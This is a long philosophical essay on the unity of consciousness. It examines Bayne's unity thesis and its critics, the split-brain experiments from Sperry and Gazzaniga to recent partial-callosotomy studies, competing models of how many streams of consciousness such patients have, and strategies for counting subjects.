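Bayne applies this approach to anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own impairment and may insist that they can move a paralysed arm, and to schizophrenia, in which some patients experience thoughts as somebody else's. He grants that these patients suffer failures of access unity, representational unity and the unity of self-consciousness, but denies that their experiences are phenomenally disunified. A patient who insists that her arm moves may have no experience of its failing to move, in which case the critic can't point to two disunified experiences. If she does have that experience but misjudges it, it may still be unified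 with the rest. Similarly, someone can attribute a thought to a stranger and still experience it together with his doctor's voice. Bayne doesn't identify the unity of consciousness with consistency or with a sense of ownership, so these conditions don't refute him, although they do refute philosophers who make that identification.

In his review of the book, Sydney Shoemaker (2011) thinks that answering counterexamples in this way shows only that the thesis may well be true, whereas Bayne repeatedly calls it "secure". Masrour similarly complains that Bayne mostly shows that the evidence is compatible with unity and offers little positive reason to expect it.

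### A false thesis or a second subject

Suppose a critic succeeds at both steps, and shows that a living body hosts two simultaneous experiences that are not unified. She still hasn't refuted the unity thesis, because she could give up any one of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The body hosts two simultaneous experiences that are not phenomenally unified.
2. A single subject has both experiences.
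3. All the experiences a subject has at one time are phenomenally unified.

Bayne's unity thesis holds that a subject's experiences at any one time are always unified. It conflicts with the view that a split-brain patient is one subject with two streams of consciousness. Marks would give up the unity thesis, while Schechter finds two subjects in the patient. Bayne denies that there are two streams, and in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) he proposes that such patients have one stream, which switches between the hemispheres.

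We can't use the thesis to decide between Marks and Schechter. It entails that no single subject has two experiences that are not unified. Someone who already accepts it can therefore infer a second subject from a break in unity, but someone who doubts it needs another reason to think there are two. Marks likewise needs a reason independent of unity to think there is only one. Without an independent way of counting subjects, a defender can save the thesis from any evidence by adding a subject, so whether anything could count against it depends on what a subject is.

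For most of his book Bayne takes subjects of experience to be animals, which in our case means human beings, largely because this makes the boundaries between subjects easy to find. This reading makes his unity thesis much easier to test but also harder to defend. As Mendelovici notes, Bayne cannot answer the split-brain evidence by saying that the patient houses two subjects, because the patient is only one animal.

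### A self made from a stream

In his last chapter Bayne abandons the assumption that selves are animals. Shoemaker's review explains the reasoning with the example of Cerberus, a single animal with two heads and a self in each. If selves were animals, Cerberus would be only one self. Bayne also rejects the view, descended from Locke, that a self is a network of causally integrated mental states, because one such network could support two streams of consciousness. He wants the link between a self and the unity of consciousness to be part of what a self is, so he constructs selves out of streams.

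The simplest view is that a self is its stream of consciousness, but Bayne thinks this doesn't explain why the same self is there when a new stream begins after an interruption such as dreamless sleep. If a self is instead the machinery that generates the stream, it might have two streams at once, because the same machinery might generate both.

Bayne's solution is that the self is an intentional entity, something that exists only as the object of mental representations. Our experiences represent themselves as belonging to someone, whom we call "I". Because of how human minds work, all the experiences in one phenomenal field represent the same owner, and that owner is the self. Experiences in two simultaneous fields would represent two selves. On this account, a self necessarily has a unified consciousness at any one time, and the unity thesis is a conceptual truth.

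Shoemaker says he doesn't understand this view. He doubts that an inventory of what exists should include things that are merely objects of thought. Bayne argues that selves aren't fictional in the way Hercule Poirot is, because we can contrast Poirot with real detectives but can't contrast our selves with any more real kind of self. Shoemaker replies that we can still contrast selves with real things of other kinds, which may be enough to make them fictional. The view also makes it hard to say who feels a pain. It seems odd that something that exists only by being represented could be in agony, but if the organism has the pain instead, the organism is again a subject of experience.

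Shoemaker is also puzzled that Bayne spends so long defending the thesis on a conception of the subject that he finally rejects. This is easier to explain, because whether human animals ever have two streams of consciousness at once is an interesting empirical question whatever selves turn out to be. But a person with two streams is one subject with a disunified consciousness if subjects are animals, while she hosts two subjects, each with a unified consciousness, if subjects are the selves of Bayne's last chapter. On the second conception, we have to count the streams before we can count the selves, so the number of selves is not independent evidence about unity.

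### Whether the thesis is trivial

Duindam (2019), in *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis*, argues that the thesis is only trivially true. He says that Bayne and Chalmers never define "subject", and he looks for a suitable definition. "Person" is too narrow for a thesis about all conscious beings, and so is "thinking being", since something might be conscious without thinking. That leaves something like "conscious mind". He argues that we can tell one conscious mind from two only by asking whether there is a single thing it is like to be that mind. If there are two such things, and nothing it is like to have both together, there are two minds. A subject is then just a unified stream of consciousness, and the thesis amounts to the claim that any unified stream of consciousness is unified.

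Apparent counterexamples then disappear. When Michael Tye writes that split-brain patients sometimes have a divided consciousness but remain one person, Duindam takes him to mean that one person sometimes contains two subjects. Duindam gives a similar answer to Bayne and Chalmers, who claim that the thesis conflicts with higher-order thought theories, on which a mental state is conscious when its subject has a thought about being in it. They say someone could surely think "I am in A" and "I am in B" without thinking "I am in A and B". Duindam suggests that an unconscious joint thought might always be present. If not, higher-order theories would entail only that human beings sometimes contain several subjects. That result is still uncomfortable, so even a trivial thesis may help us evaluate a theory of consciousness when combined with it.

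Duindam thinks that reading "subjects" as human beings changes the topic. On that reading, the unity thesis becomes the claim that no human being has ever had disunified experiences, which is substantive but contingent and limited to one species. Duindam is right that this is weaker than the 2003 thesis, and Bayne already concedes this in his disclaimers about necessity. But Bayne need not define "subject" as "human being". He takes subjects to be animals and confines his evidence to our own species.

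The triviality argument is less convincing as a claim about every plausible definition of a subject. Duindam himself considers a definition that makes the thesis substantive. Under this definition, experiences belong to one subject if each is unified with at least one other. (It should also require an unbroken chain, or it would combine two unconnected pairs into one subject.) Suppose that P1 is unified with P2, and P2 with P3, but P1 is not unified with P3. The three experiences would belong to one subject, and the thesis would be false of that subject. Duindam rejects the definition because there might instead be two subjects who share P2. The philosopher Luke Roelofs has argued that such overlap is conceivable, and Duindam thinks a definition shouldn't exclude it in advance.

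Duindam's own definition also fails by that standard. If "subject" means "unified stream", then Marks contradicts himself when he describes one subject with two streams, which is hard to believe. Duindam also treats "no human being could have disunified experiences" and "no human being could be two subjects" as logically equivalent. But Marks accepts that a human being can have two streams and denies that this makes two subjects, so the equivalence assumes what is in dispute.

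A defender can also object that Duindam infers what "subject" means from how we would count subjects. Unity might be our best evidence that experiences belong to one subject without being what makes them belong to it. Duindam would ask what else could. One answer, which Shoemaker's review describes, is that a self must have mechanisms that tend to produce and preserve phenomenal unity, but those mechanisms can fail. This view isn't limited to human beings, and it allows a single self to have disunified experiences. Duindam objects that such accounts still treat a lack of unity as a reason to deny that two experiences have the same subject. But other reasons, such as shared memories and intentions, could outweigh it, and the unity thesis would be trivial only if a lack of unity always settled the matter.

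This answer keeps the thesis from being trivial but makes its strongest version false, because on Shoemaker's view a self's unifying mechanisms could fail. Defending the thesis for every possible subject therefore requires explaining why such a failure would always produce a second subject, without simply defining "subject" to include unity. Bayne and Chalmers recognize part of the problem. They consider the suggestion that our notion of a subject presupposes unity, but object that this would not explain why experiences come in unified fields. Duindam agrees that the question of why they do is worth asking.

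### Unity without subjects

Masrour thinks we can state the essential link between consciousness and unity without mentioning subjects. According to the encyclopedia, he proposes that, necessarily, every experience is unified with some other experience that is neither a part of it nor a whole containing it. For example, the driver's experience of the song is unified with her view of the crossing. It follows that no experience can occur alone. Taken literally, the principle conflicts with Bayne's idea of a total experience, because everything unified with a total experience is part of it. A supporter of Bayne who accepted the principle would have to exempt total experiences from it.

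The principle fits Masrour's own account of unity, which starts from experienced relations. We can hear a noise as coming from an engine, or see one billiard ball make another move. He calls two experiences "bound" when an experience of such a relation connects them. A unity path is a chain of bound experiences, and on his account a set of experiences is unified because one such path includes them all. He doesn't need to find an all-encompassing experience by introspection, so Hill's complaint doesn't apply to his account. The account also rules out partial unity, because if one path leads from A to B and another from B to C, then a path leads from A to C.

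Bayne seems committed to denying that unity always requires such connections. Suppose someone's whole consciousness consisted of seeing a red wall, feeling sad and thinking that broccoli is healthy. If she could have these experiences together without experiencing any relation between them, Masrour's account would be false. Masrour replies that we don't yet know whether this is conceivable, since our concept of unity may turn out to include connection. He could add that anyone who tries to imagine the case probably imagines the sadness and the thought as simultaneous, which is an experienced relation.

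Masrour's principle is compatible with two streams of consciousness in one body, because every experience could be unified with others in its own stream. This is so whether one subject has both streams or each stream has its own subject.

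## Split-brain patients and the number of streams of consciousness

Split-brain patients are the best-known candidates for having two streams of consciousness at once. Surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. This surgery began in the early 1940s as a last resort against severe epilepsy, because it stops a seizure in one hemisphere from spreading to the other. Some surgeons cut only the corpus callosum, while others also cut smaller bundles between the hemispheres, called commissures. Both operations spare the structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and these still connect the two sides. Surgeons seldom perform either operation now, so the evidence comes from a small group of patients.

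### The classic experiments

The experiments that Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s rely on the brain's crossed wiring. When someone looks at a point, whatever lies to the left of it goes first to her right hemisphere, and whatever lies to the right goes first to her left hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere also controls speech. These divisions make no difference while the corpus callosum is intact, because it passes information between the hemispheres.

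The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the effect of the operation with the word TAXABLE. The patient looks at a point in the middle of a screen, and the experimenter flashes the word so that TAX falls to the left of the point and ABLE to the right. The flash is too short for her to move her eyes; *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren 2025) describes experiments in which it lasts a tenth of a second. TAX therefore reaches only her right hemisphere, and ABLE only her left. When asked what word she saw, she says "ABLE", but when asked to write it with her left hand, she typically writes TAX. She can use each half of the word separately but can't use them together, so access unity has failed.

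Schechter describes a trial in which a split-brain patient has to understand the words, so his left hand can't merely be copying a shape. The experimenter flashes KEY on the left and RING on the right, then shows the patient pictures of a key, a ring and a keyring. The patient says he saw RING and denies having seen anything on the left. His right hand picks the ring, his left hand picks the key, and neither hand picks the keyring. If the experimenter asks whether the two words were the same, the patient has to guess.

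The patient's speech is what we would expect from someone who saw RING but not KEY, while his left hand's choice is what we would expect from someone who saw KEY. Schechter compares the experimenter to a customer who keeps emailing a company. If each reply shows an understanding of the latest message but never of how it relates to the earlier ones, the customer will suspect that different employees are answering.

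Information can still get from one hemisphere to the other through the outside world. Once the patient's left hand has pointed to the key, both hemispheres can see the picture and he can infer that the word on the left was KEY, much as one person might find out what another has seen. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) describe a patient called Joe, whom MacKay and MacKay trained to play a guessing game with himself. They flashed a digit to his left, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to ask for a higher or lower number until he said the right one. Although this looks like a game between two players, de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and used the game only to find the word for it.

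### Everyday conduct

These patients hardly seem divided outside the laboratory. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, they move about, talk and deal with other people as they did before surgery, and their IQ is unchanged. The surgeon Joseph Bogen called this their "social ordinariness". They also don't notice any shrinking of their visual field, though one might expect them to if the speaking hemisphere had lost half of it. De Haan and colleagues think a conscious but mute right hemisphere would probably have made itself known.

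The argument that split-brain patients have one stream of consciousness because they ordinarily act like one person is weaker than it sounds. Nobody has observed their everyday behaviour in much detail, as de Haan and colleagues admit. The laboratory trials work only because the experimenter prevents the patient from moving her eyes and head as she normally would. When she looks around a room, both hemispheres soon receive much the same information. Two streams with nearly the same contents, in one body with one set of habits, might well produce conduct that looks like one person's. Ordinary conduct therefore doesn't refute the view that there are two streams, but anyone who holds that view has to explain how the streams stay coordinated.

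### Pinto's challenge

According to the textbooks, a split-brain patient can report things on the left only with the left hand, and things on the right only with the right hand or in words. But OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, notes that earlier researchers described this pattern without measuring how strict it was. A pattern without exceptions would suggest two independent perceivers, but a strong tendency with many exceptions would not.

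Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the cut between their hemispheres was complete. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes five experiments in which pictures or shapes appeared on one or both sides of a screen. The patients had to locate, identify or compare them, answering in words or with either hand.

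Both patients failed to compare things on opposite sides of the screen, as the textbooks predict. But they noticed things anywhere on the screen, and they recognized location, orientation and identity well above chance, whichever way they gave their answers. The researchers also asked how confident the patients were, to check that they were conscious of what they reported and not guessing. The way they gave their answers made no difference even when they were confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation splits visual perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

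Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, reply that two separate streams could produce the same results. One possible mechanism is cross-cueing, in which activity in one hemisphere causes a slight movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that gives the other hemisphere a clue. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Hillyard tested a patient, L.B., who could name any number from 2 to 9 flashed on his left but took longer for larger numbers. L.B. admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". The researchers couldn't tell whether tiny muscle movements or connections inside the brain carried the signal.

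Connections beneath the cortex may also carry crude information about where things are. In simple pointing tasks, each hemisphere may be able to control either hand, so no information has to cross. Volz and colleagues illustrate this with the patient J.W. When researchers flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as though he had combined the words. When they flashed "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. Volz and colleagues infer that each hemisphere moved the hand in turn, and that J.W. never combined the words into the idea of a hot dog.

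Pinto's team answered that cross-cueing takes time, yet their patients pointed to a location about as fast when the information had to cross between hemispheres as when it didn't. Volz and colleagues reply that the patients had had many years to practise, and that there would be no delay if a hemisphere controlled the hand on its own side. But control of the hand can't explain correct spoken answers about things on the left. Cross-cueing could explain those answers, especially where the patient chose from a short list, but it should make them slower. Pinto's team didn't report reaction times for those experiments, which would have been the most useful measurement.

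The two teams also describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues predicted that location would cross between the hemispheres more easily than identity, and say that Pinto's team found this. In their summary, Pinto and colleagues report that identity was recognized well however the patients responded. The disagreement is partly about which experiments count, since Volz and colleagues accept that in several of them the patients answered accurately in words about things on the left. Volz and colleagues show that two streams could have produced Pinto's results, but they don't have evidence that the patients were cueing themselves.

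### Common ground in 2020

The review by de Haan and colleagues has twelve authors from both sides of the dispute, including Pinto, Volz, Hillyard, Schechter and Bayne. They agree that every patient tested so far can detect and locate a stimulus anywhere in view, and report it with either hand or in words. When earlier patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant they saw something they couldn't name.

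Most patients can't compare shapes or objects on opposite sides of the visual field, but they can combine some other kinds of information. If the experimenter shows one slanted line on each side, patients can judge whether the two would meet or run parallel if extended. If a dot flashes on one side and then a second dot flashes nearby on the other side, they can tell whether the dot seemed to move.

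Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry showed patients composite faces, each made from halves of two different faces. When patients had to name the face, they mostly named the one on the right. When they had to find a matching picture, they mostly matched the half on the left, whichever hand they pointed with. So the response seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the hand used, and perception seems more divided than the control of action.

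About consciousness, the authors agree only that the evidence is insufficient. They define unified consciousness as subject unity, meaning that the brain contains a single first-person perspective. This definition conflates being one subject with having one stream of experience, which the dispute about streams treats as separate. If Charles Marks was right that a patient could be one subject with two streams, evidence that one agent controls the whole body would not show that this agent's experiences are unified. One possibility the authors suggest is that a single agent experiences an unintegrated stream of information, like someone watching a film whose sound lags behind the picture.

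A proposed new experiment would test whether the hemispheres make separate decisions. The patient would choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something, and a scanner would read the imagery from each hemisphere separately. Unrelated choices would count against a single agent. Consistently matching choices would count against two independent agents, but less strongly than they might seem to, because a lifetime of shared habits or the remaining connections between the hemispheres could lead both to the same option.

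### A centimetre of fibres

Researchers have more recently studied how much of the corpus callosum a brain needs to integrate information. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez 2025) reports that the surgeon of the crucial patient, BT, intended to cut the whole bundle but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. This left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, in a region called the splenium. Anatomists associate the splenium with vision, and the parts further forward with touch and other functions. Researchers therefore expected BT to combine visual information from the two sides but almost nothing else.

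Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. They used simple bedside tests of vision, touch, language and arranging coloured blocks. In one touch test, they touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to show where, using either the same hand or the matching place on the other hand. They also put everyday objects into one hand and asked the patient to name them. The touch results, as correct answers out of trials attempted, were as follows.

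| Patient | Months since surgery at first testing | Touch located, same hand | Touch located, other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (splenium intact) | 70 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| TJ (complete cut) | 34 | 26/26 | 4/30 | 6/6 | 0/1 |
| LJ (complete cut) | 26 | 3/4 | 0/3 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| NR (complete cut) | 6 | 7/8 | 3/8 | 5/5 | 3/5 |

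BT passed every test, including those of vision and language. TJ had only one trial at naming an object in her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand with her left thumb. Like Sperry's patients, the three people with complete cuts did well when a task stayed within one hemisphere and usually failed when it required both.

These numbers are very small, and the researchers count three out of five as compatible with chance only by making the debatable assumption that a patient has a one-in-five chance of guessing each object. That is right only if NR knew which five objects to expect. If he didn't, naming three of them was far better than guessing, and his hemispheres were not fully disconnected.

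Bekir and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against the unified control that Pinto's team reported. But they tested the three patients with complete cuts within three years of surgery, while Pinto's patients had lived with theirs for many years. If patients gradually learn to pass information between the hemispheres, we would expect the more recent patients to fail, and their failures wouldn't show how Pinto's patients succeeded.

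*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, examined the same patients' brain activity. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that four patients had complete cuts and two had partial ones, with 100 healthy adults for comparison. While the patients lay at rest in a scanner that tracks blood flow, the researchers measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. Connectivity between the hemispheres collapsed after complete cuts but looked nearly normal in both partial cases, including BT's.

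The two studies suggest that a small remnant of the corpus callosum can support the integration of sight, touch and language, at least given years to adapt. All four of Bekir's patients kept their commissures and the structures beneath the cortex, but only BT passed every test, so those routes alone are evidently not enough. Nobody tested BT soon after his surgery, so he may have regained these abilities over the following six years or never lost them. The size of the remnant may also matter, since an earlier patient, J.K.N., who perhaps kept less of the splenium, could combine only some kinds of information.

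Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, told Fernandez that BT could be "direct evidence" that unified consciousness requires only a critical section at the back of the brain to be connected. But the tests measure only what BT can report and do, and the scans measure only correlated blood flow. The studies identify connections that are enough for access unity, and phenomenal unity still has to be inferred from it. BT, like a healthy person, shows no obvious disunity to explain, so the dispute over the number of streams is still about patients with complete cuts.

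### One divided stream of access, or two streams of experience

Some early researchers held that only the hemisphere with language is conscious, which would leave a single stream and make the left hand's skills unconscious. Few hold this view now. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, cite evidence that both hemispheres are capable of introspection. The left hand's choices are also hard to dismiss as unconscious, because picking out a key in response to a word requires understanding the word, working out what such an object would be like and choosing it from several others.

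Bayne and Chalmers once suggested that both hemispheres contribute to a single stream and that the operation damages only access. On this view, the patient consciously sees TAX and ABLE together but can't report or use them together. The view explains why she feels whole, and they supported it by analogy with Sperling's letters.

But a bottleneck can't explain why a patient fails with one familiar word of seven letters. A defender might answer, as Torin Alter has suggested, that cutting the corpus callosum could impede the mechanisms of access without affecting those of experience. The failure would then come from a missing channel rather than a limited one. De Haan and colleagues describe how Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, on which consciousness depends on neither attention nor report, leads to a similar view. They note that when healthy people follow moving objects on both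 sides, each hemisphere tracks only the objects on one side, but people still seem to experience all of them.

Lövgren argues that phenomenal disunity explains the failure better. If someone can reason from a perception and act on it, the best explanation is usually that she consciously experiences it. If she can't, we should presume that she doesn't. He extends this to pairs of perceptions, so if the patient can't use KEY and RING together, we should presume that she doesn't experience them together. This is an inference to the best explanation, so the mere possibility of unity without access doesn't refute it. His conclusion is also conditional on one subject having both experiences, because his definition of disunity requires it.

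Bayne himself gave up the model. Failures of access are the strongest behavioural evidence available of phenomenal disunity, and according to the encyclopedia, he worried that disregarding them would leave the debate without an empirical basis. This is a good reason for an investigator to set the model aside, but it doesn't show that the model is false.

On the two-stream model, these failures occur because each hemisphere has its own stream, and neither stream contains an experience of the whole word. The best evidence for the model comes from tasks in which two streams should do better than one. Holtzman and Gazzaniga found that patients could remember two different visual patterns, one on each side, when healthy people could not. Luck and colleagues found that patients searched a display about twice as fast when half of it appeared on each side, an advantage that healthy people didn't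 show. Volz and colleagues count this as evidence for two streams of visual consciousness, but it shows only that the hemispheres can work independently, which unconscious processes also do in everybody. The argument is stronger given that the right hemisphere can match pictures to words and remember them for a later test.

Critics of the two-stream model point to the patients' ordinary behaviour, to the information that does combine across the hemispheres, and to the patients' apparent failure to notice any conflict between them. Defenders can attribute much of the ordinary behaviour to eye and head movements that keep the two streams similar. They can also say that patients don't notice conflict because neither stream contains both of the clashing contents. But a patient can see what her hands do, so one might expect her to be more puzzled. TJ, one of Bekir's patients, failed to arrange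 coloured blocks with her right hand and said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then built most of the patterns without difficulty. Perhaps she didn't notice a conflict because she had already found an explanation for her failure.

### Bayne's switch model

In Bayne's later model, the patient has a single stream of consciousness that can switch between hemispheres. At any moment only one hemisphere is conscious, the one that has won the competition for attention. When the patient says "ABLE", the stream is in her left hemisphere, and when her left hand writes "TAX", it is in her right. The main evidence is that when one hemisphere takes control, or prepares to act, the patient sometimes loses awareness of what the other is processing. Bayne also argues that if the patient is one subject, the unity thesis allows her only one stream, but this won't persuade anyone who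 doubts the thesis.

Bayne's switch model has difficulty explaining behavior that seems to use both hemispheres at once, such as driving or cooking. Bayne suggests that one hemisphere may control most everyday behavior, or that the stream may switch between hemispheres too fast for anyone to notice. He also suggests that everyday tasks may need only diffuse attention, so one stream could span both hemispheres. Accepting this last suggestion means giving up the rule that only one hemisphere is conscious at a time.

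Christopher Hill doubts that the hemispheres compete in the way Bayne's account of attention requires, because paying attention to one spot tends to reduce attention to its surroundings on the same side, with little effect on the other side. The search experiment by Luck and colleagues is also a problem for Bayne's model. Both hemispheres apparently searched at the same time, so Bayne would have to say that one of them searched unconsciously.

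Bayne thinks the most serious problem is that a patient whose stream moved between hemispheres with conflicting information should sometimes notice the change. He points to patients with other kinds of brain damage who don't notice their impairments. Their cases make it less surprising that a split-brain patient wouldn't notice, but they have usually lost an ability, whereas she would be gaining and losing half of her visual field many times a day.

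The switch model and the two-stream model are still hard to tell apart by experiment. According to the encyclopedia, the hemispheres are largely isolated from each other on both models, and both are compatible with one hemisphere controlling behaviour at a given time. They differ on whether the other hemisphere is conscious meanwhile. Bayne's switch model is attractive if experience requires focused attention and the hemispheres compete for it. But if experience doesn't require focused attention, the losing hemisphere may have its own stream of consciousness even while it isn't controlling behaviour.

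### Streams that join and separate

On hybrid models, the number of streams varies with circumstances. Susan Hurley, and more recently Peter Godfrey-Smith, defended versions on which a patient has two streams when a demanding task divides the hemispheres, but one in undemanding daily life. This fits both the apparent disunity in experiments and the apparent unity of ordinary behaviour. However, the same fibres are severed in both settings, so defenders need to explain what joins the streams outside the laboratory.

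Hurley answers that the processes underlying experience can extend outside the brain. When the patient turns her head, the movement changes what both hemispheres receive, and these loops of action and feedback could integrate the hemispheres as nerve fibres do in other people. Godfrey-Smith supports this with a comparison across species. Only placental mammals have extensive direct connections between the hemispheres. Other mammals have fewer, birds fewer still, and reptiles and fish the fewest, but most of these animals behave as single agents. If a fish can have one mind with so few connections between its hemispheres, perhaps a split-brain patient can too.

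Critics such as Schechter and Bayne reply that a mind ends at the senses and muscles, so signals that pass through them are communication between minds, or between parts of the body, and can't unify a mind. Two dancers adjust to each other through constant feedback, but they don't share a stream of consciousness. The animal evidence is also indirect. A fish acts as a unit, but whether its experiences are unified is as uncertain as it is for the split-brain patient.

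In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (2026), Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned eight patients, six with complete cuts and two with partial ones, at rest and during fifteen minutes of film. While the patients watched, connectivity between the hemispheres rose in many networks, including some well beyond those for sensation and movement. A hybrid theorist would expect this, since the film gives both hemispheres a common input. But a common input would also synchronize activity in the brains of two people watching the same film. The result therefore shows that the outside world can synchronize separate hemispheres, which might help patients to coordinate their behaviour, but it is as consistent with two similar streams of consciousness as with one.

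### One fear or two

Even in the laboratory the hemispheres seem to share some states, and emotion is the usual example. Suppose the patient who sees TAX and ABLE is also afraid, and her fear is available together with either sight. Surgeons don't cut the structures beneath the cortex, where many researchers think emotional experience arises. She might then have one fear that is phenomenally unified with each sight, although the two sights are not unified with each other. The two streams would overlap, as defenders of partial unity believe, and the two-stream model would be false.

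Schechter argues that the neural basis of emotional experience isn't confined to the structures beneath the cortex, so each hemisphere might generate its own fear. Nobody has settled where in the brain emotional experience arises. Even if she is right, the same problem may come up with other states that the hemispheres seem to share.

The more general reply is that the fear is duplicated, so the patient has two fears that feel exactly alike, one in each stream. Both have the same cause, as when one loud bang frightens two people. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system integrates information, suggests how this could happen. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, he models a brain that has lost its callosal connections and finds that it breaks into two highly integrated systems, one for each hemisphere. A larger system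 includes both hemispheres and their common input from below the cortex, but it integrates far less information. Tononi holds that each hemisphere has a private conscious experience, and he thinks these common inputs probably explain why emotional arousal seems to be shared.

Bayne distinguishes experiences by subject, time and felt character, so he rejects the possibility of duplication, in which one subject has two fears that feel the same at the same moment. A two-stream theorist could instead distinguish the fears by the brain processes that produce them. Bayne replies that this would break the connection between experience and introspection, since the subject could never discover by introspection how many fears she had.

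That reply would be stronger if introspection could settle how many streams there are, but it can't if Hurley is right that a subject couldn't tell matching streams from a single one. Bayne's scheme also rules out two fears only if the patient is a single subject. If each stream has its own subject, the fears belong to different subjects, and by his own principle there are two.

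## Two procedures for counting subjects

Whether a frightened split-brain patient has one fear or two depends on how many subjects she contains, so we need a way of counting subjects that doesn't assume the answer. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer 2024) describes two. In the duplication strategy, we first show that more than one part of an animal could support experience, then ask whether the experiences belong to the same subject. In the mind-first strategy, we count the animal's minds, then ask which of them are conscious. Neither strategy requires a theory of what subjects are, only something easier to count, such as minds, that comes in the same number as subjects.

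### Half a brain is enough

The evidence for the duplication strategy comes from hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove or disconnect one hemisphere, usually to stop severe seizures. Nobody seriously doubts that people are conscious after this operation. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, mentions patients who later finished college and held regular jobs. People can survive the loss of either hemisphere. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* describes four adults, three of whom had lost most of the right hemisphere and one most of the left.

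Schechter compares people who have had a hemisphere removed with the two halves of a split-brain patient. She calls the whole patient minus the left hemisphere "R", and the whole patient minus the right hemisphere "L". R includes the structures beneath the cortex and the rest of the body, all of which it shares with L, so R is very like a person who has just had the left hemisphere removed. Gottlieb and Fischer connect the two cases with what they call the duplication principle: if one thing is sufficient for conscious experience, so is anything with the same intrinsic make-up. Since the person without a left hemisphere is conscious, the principle implies that R is sufficient for conscious experience, and by the same reasoning so is L.

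The comparison would be much weaker for an isolated hemisphere. Surgeons sometimes leave a disconnected hemisphere in the skull. Neuroscience News reported in 2025 that Marcello Massimini and colleagues had recorded slow waves in such hemispheres years after surgery, while the patients were awake. The waves resembled those of deep sleep or anaesthesia, which suggests that an isolated hemisphere has little or no experience. This doesn't count against R or L, because each hemisphere of a split-brain patient keeps its connections to the lower brain and the body.

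A brain that has had years to adapt to the loss of a hemisphere may no longer be a good duplicate of R or L, which is presumably why Gottlieb and Fischer refer to patients who have recently had the operation. The Wada test avoids this problem. Before some brain operations, doctors anaesthetize one hemisphere for a few minutes and give the patient language and memory tasks, then repeat the procedure on the other side. Blackmon explains that the patient shows the normal signs of consciousness with either hemisphere asleep. But the drug usually reaches only two of the three main arteries on that side, so part of the anaesthetized hemisphere may still be awake.

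Some philosophers reject the duplication principle because they think consciousness depends partly on things outside the subject, such as what its senses evolved to detect. Gottlieb and Fischer answer that this makes no difference here, since R and the hemispherectomy patient have the same evolutionary history.

The principle does not establish that there are two subjects. R and L may each be sufficient for experience while together supporting the experience of one subject, just as each engine of an aeroplane may be able to keep it in the air, but there is only one flight when both are running. Gottlieb and Fischer therefore conclude at this stage only that there are two "loci", or physical sources, of consciousness.

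Blackmon draws a stronger conclusion. He assumes that a thing's conscious experiences depend only on its intrinsic physical properties, and argues that if the left hemisphere supports a mind while the right is anaesthetized, it must have supported that mind before the drug. An ordinary brain would then host at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole, and many more if we repeat the argument for smaller regions that a person could lose. One can reply that a hemisphere's own activity changes when its partner stops sending it signals, so its intrinsic properties are no longer the same. The duplication strategy doesn't lead to Blackmon's conclusion, because it counts a second subject only where access unity fails. An ordinary person also contains an R and an L, but she can use what R sees together with what L sees.

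### From a failure of access to a second subject

The patient who sees KEY on the left and RING on the right picks out a key and a ring with his hands, but never a keyring. The argument that he contains two subjects relies on several principles. Gottlieb and Fischer state the links between access unity, phenomenal unity and subject unity as equivalences, but it helps to separate the two directions of each equivalence, because they support different inferences.

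| Principle | What it adds to the argument | Whether philosophers dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| An intrinsic duplicate of something sufficient for experience is also sufficient for experience | R and L can each support experience | Some do, but their objection hardly affects this case |
| Every experience has a subject that has it nonderivatively | Something sees KEY in its own right, and something sees RING | Hardly anyone does |
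| Phenomenally unified experiences are access-unified | The failure to combine KEY and RING shows a break in phenomenal unity | Yes, and this is the most contested step; Bayne and Chalmers deny it |
| A subject's experiences at one time are phenomenally unified | The break in unity shows that there are at least two subjects | Yes; Marks denied it |
| Access-unified experiences are phenomenally unified, and phenomenally unified experiences have a single subject | There are no more than two subjects | Yes; Roelofs argues that experiences of different subjects could be unified |

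If all these principles are true, R and L are each associated with one subject, and the patient as a whole sees the two words only derivatively.

The inference from access to phenomenal unity can't hold without exceptions. If people consciously see all of Sperling's letters, the principle behind the inference implies that their experiences of the rows are not unified, and the next principle in the table implies that anyone who glances at the card contains several subjects. A defender could restrict the principle to contents small enough for one person to report together, as two short words clearly are. Even then, the operation might have damaged only access, so the argument shows at most that a second subject is likely.

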